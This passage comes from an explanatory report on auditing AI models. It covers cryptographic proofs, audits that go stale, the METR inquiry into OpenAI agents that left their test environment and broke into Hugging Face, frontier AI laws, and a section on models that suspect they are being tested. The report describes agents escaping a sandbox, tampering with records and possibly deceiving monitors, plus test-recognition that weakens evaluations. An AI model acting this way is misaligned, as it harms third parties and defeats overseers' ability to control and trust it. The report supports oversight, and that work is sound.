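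The auditor has to trust the cryptography and, for some methods, the people who set it up. The proof covers a version of the model with slightly rounded numbers, so the auditor must also check that the rounding is too small to matter. More seriously, the proof does not show that the fingerprinted model is the one serving customers. The auditor needs further evidence for that, such as secure hardware that reports which model is running, or signed logs of every model the company loads.

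Proofs are also slow to produce. A simple model with 110 parameters made a prediction in about five millionths of a second, but proving that prediction took 0.6 seconds, over 100,000 times as long. The auditor could check the proof in 0.14 seconds. At 0.6 seconds each, proving the 1,540 predictions needed to measure a fairness gap to within 5 points would take about 15 minutes. Proofs for image models with up to 3.5 million parameters took nearly eight seconds each, and the language models in the access experiment are thousands of times larger.

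Methods that need less computing give weaker guarantees. A company can prove one in every 1,000 predictions, chosen at random, which reduces the average time per prediction to about 1.5 thousandths of a second but leaves the other 999 without a full proof. Running the model inside secure hardware at most roughly doubles the computing time, according to studies Scaramuzza and colleagues cite, but the auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for occasional checks of single decisions, such as a contested credit score.

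### Why audit findings expire

An honest and accurate audit can still go out of date. A company that rents a language model online requests it by name, and the provider decides which model that name refers to. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long an audit of such a model stays accurate. The test asked language models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini ran it in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 queries in all.

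Only one of the four models from 2025, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. It gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than others in 2025 and about €13,000 more in 2026. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects showed that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005), but no single effect changed significantly under a stricter test that allowed for differences between individual names.

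The 2025 records do not show which model answered, so the cause of the change is uncertain. The answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also changed significantly within five weeks, under the same model name. Facchini cannot say whether Anthropic altered something or whether the model's answers vary that much from one run to the next. Either would be a reason not to rely on a single audit.

Google and Mistral had retired their 2025 models, and the company hosting DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. The results for DeepSeek's newer model showed why an old audit cannot replace a new one. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement, because among the founders the model funded, the advantage of an elite university fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. But the gap in how often it funded founders from elite universities and other founders grew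 from 7 to 33 percentage points.

Facchini also read the providers' policies and contracts. Their stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice, although their policies specified six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one model to its successor and announced this in a changelog, but nothing in the responses indicated the switch.

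A yearly audit, which New York requires for hiring tools, can therefore come months after the model has changed. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the provider changes the model, and a version label on every response. An old audit is still somewhat useful as a warning, because every model favoured elite founders in all 16 runs of the original test, though the size of the advantage varied. Companies that run a model on their own computers avoid much of the problem because they decide when it changes. Companies that rent one can regularly repeat a fixed test, which took 5,400 queries per run in Facchini's design.

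## Outside audits of the most capable AI models

The companies that build the most capable AI models have mostly decided for themselves how much an outside auditor may see. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No law required OpenAI to let outsiders investigate, but it invited three researchers to do so on agreed terms.

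### The inquiry at OpenAI

Two of the researchers came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the seven questions the two sides agreed to on 29 July, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, and whether they tried to hide what they did. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

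The researchers were originally scheduled to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They started with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a larger set of 1,196 records chosen by a simpler search. They revised their report substantially after each return visit. Until the third visit, they thought a recurring term was the name of a project phase, when it was the name of an agent. Their report would have been noticeably worse if they had only had the original two days, and only OpenAI could give them more time.

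The researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own staff could not use it either. This precaution was sensible, but it kept the researchers from recreating situations to see whether the model would act the same way again. They had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents had written at the time.

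The records were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. That model had taken part in the intrusion, so it may have shared the other agents' blind spots. METR does not report that Sol shielded other agents, but an automated search for records the agents had tampered with missed several cases, which METR attributes mostly to the complexity of the material.

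OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, METR could state on the first page whether there were any undisclosed redactions important to METR's conclusions, and it stated that there were none. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, so the researchers paraphrased others.

METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. An auditor that refuses fees can still depend on companies to invite it back. METR acknowledges that its staff worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

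The agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems and how well it had responded. It also limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as METR's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report describes the earlier activity, the company's initial response and its plans for better security. METR did not see that report in advance or check its claims.

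The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did, but relies mainly on OpenAI's account of when the company noticed and what it did next. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had barely addressed OpenAI's organisational failures. California's attorney general has opened an investigation and can demand documents that METR could only request.

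### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and describe any third-party involvement, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. A developer that involved no third party can comply by saying so. Developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

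The text of the law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists what counts:

- somebody gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
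- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth requires no injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes OpenAI's test as the kind the law excludes. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill rather than to see whether its models would deceive it. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have had to show that the agents' deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. At a hearing in August, an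 official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold".

A spokesperson for the office added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This is reasonable for an ordinary theft of customer data, but here a company's own models had attacked another company, and a warning is most useful before anybody gets hurt. A federal draft from June, by contrast, did not require actual harm before an incident counted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

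The public would have learned little from a report to the state anyway. CalMatters (2025) notes that nobody can obtain these reports through public records requests. The governor and legislators can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the office will publish an annual summary from 2027.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, defends the law as a way to gather evidence while the risks are still poorly understood. Companies design their own precautions and disclose them, and public bodies check their claims. These public checks are still weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The chair of the state assembly's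 privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, now says it would have covered the breach. Nobody can test that claim, but the bill would have given an auditor a legal reason to be at OpenAI before the incident.

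### Where the law requires an outside audit

New York's RAISE Act and a new Illinois law follow the same template as California's, but only the Illinois law requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Applies from | Outside audit compulsory? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | No | Catastrophic risk |
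| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | Catastrophic risk |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Yes, yearly, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the act, which centres on catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Not under the Act itself; a voluntary code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Severe risks to health, safety, security and fundamental rights |

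Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports fines in Illinois of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor will check compliance with the act, which in large part means checking whether a developer followed its own safety plan, however weak that plan is. The EU's audits have had a similar problem with platforms' own benchmarks.

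The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, separately from high-risk systems. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They may do the testing themselves, but the Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model.

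The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI did, agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models as well. They can skip this if they can show that the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signatories also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within days, even if nobody is hurt. The code might therefore have covered the Hugging Face incident, although the main model involved was not on the market.

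None of the three state laws requires a developer to compare how its model treats different groups or to explain a model's decision about a person. The EU's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, so large-scale discrimination could qualify, but the code singles out four other dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A model could pass every audit in the table and still rank women's CVs below men's. An employer or regulator would have to check for that bias under hiring laws.

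### Government testers and models that recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading companies' models, often before release. It examines whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether users can bypass its safeguards, and whether it acts as its developer intended when it works unsupervised. The institute does not need companies' fees, as a commercial auditor does, but it has relied on their agreement for early access.

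Better access alone may not solve the problem of models suspecting that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the institute in December 2026, reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of the cases it classifies as real work, and in none of those it classifies as possible tests. If it classifies every test case as real work, a tester who runs 500 cases should see about 50 forbidden actions. If it classifies 96% of them as possible tests, only 20 cases remain in which it could take the action, and the tester should see about two. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs 29 cases in the first situation and about 750 in the second. If the model classifies every case as a possible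 test, the tester will see no forbidden actions, however many cases they run.

This is a worst case. The 96% measures suspicion, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would. But a clean result could also come from a model that behaved well only because it suspected a test, so it is weaker evidence than the same result from a model that suspected nothing. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test, whereas a model can learn to recognise when it is being tested without anyone intending it.

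Testers can make their cases more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work. They can also compare cases in which the model writes that it suspects a test with cases in which it doesn't. However, the two sets may differ in other ways, and a model may suspect a test without writing so. A tester with access to the hidden layers can try to suppress the internal signals associated with suspicion and see whether the model behaves worse. This is another use for the deeper access that helped most with detecting dishonesty in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

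### The proposals of autumn 2026

Three bills in Congress would give outside testing of the most capable AI models a legal basis. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. California's government also recommended compulsory standards that month, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

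| Proposal | Who would check | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations set up by the new regulator | Block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations set up by the new regulator | Refuse approval, which every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Block models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
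| Amodei's plan | Outside testers, and evaluators inside companies | Block risky training |
| California's recommendations | Independent testers during training, development and use | Order an immediate shutdown; limit AI that designs its own successors |

Amodei also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a clearer claim. Most of the Act's measures would take effect after 18 months.

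When the checks happen matters as much as who does them. OpenAI had not released the main model in the Hugging Face incident, so a rule that applies only at release might not have covered that model. Evaluators already inside the company might have noticed the agents' activity in May. But they would have needed the right records, and METR's researchers needed three visits to get reasonably complete ones, even though they knew what they were looking for.

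Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outside auditors with more independence but less access. Embedded evaluators would resemble the federal examiners who inspect banks, and their scrutiny could likewise weaken when the government's priorities change. Evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers for years may also come to see its problems as the engineers do. A law could use both, with government staff inside the company and separate auditors who periodically check their work.

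The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a narrower idea, in which companies would log every case where an agent clearly acted against its developer's intentions and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. The May activity would have been investigated if OpenAI had logged it as serious. A legal duty would take that decision away from the company, and could also stop it from choosing the questions in an investigation of itself.

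### Regulatory capture and other objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large AI companies can afford auditors and lawyers, and rivals that can't afford them might never catch up.

Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to the largest developers. Illinois requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and even a $5 million audit would cost such a company less than 1% of that revenue. Amodei's waiting period would also bind Anthropic, which has one of the strongest models and so has much to lose from a delay. These replies address the worry about costs well, but they are less convincing about a power to block training, which could preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began.

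Companies can also capture an audit by influencing what it measures. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, which included compulsory audits, and have called for a stronger SB 53 since the breach. OpenAI also supported two California laws that Newsom signed in September. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) explains that one creates a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. Neither law makes audits of leading developers compulsory, so the state's November recommendations proposed doing so. A company's support for a rule is a reason to check who would write the audit criteria and who could refuse access, though it is a poor guide to whether the rule is good.

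The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because national and international standards are still developing and California's could conflict with them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The objection has some merit, since Illinois's audits begin in January 2028, California's register need not open until January 2029, and a developer could face different requirements in each state. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have solved the problem by overriding state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* called the override controversial and objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

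Others doubt that a legislature can write useful tests. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argued in comments published by Capitol Releases that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants independent verifiers to compete and be held accountable for real-world results. Competition could improve their methods, but verifiers that developers choose and pay would also compete by being lenient, unless the government assigned the verifiers or punished those that missed serious faults.

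All of these plans need people who understand the models but do not work for the companies, and there are few such people. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Demand for such people may soon rise sharply. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.
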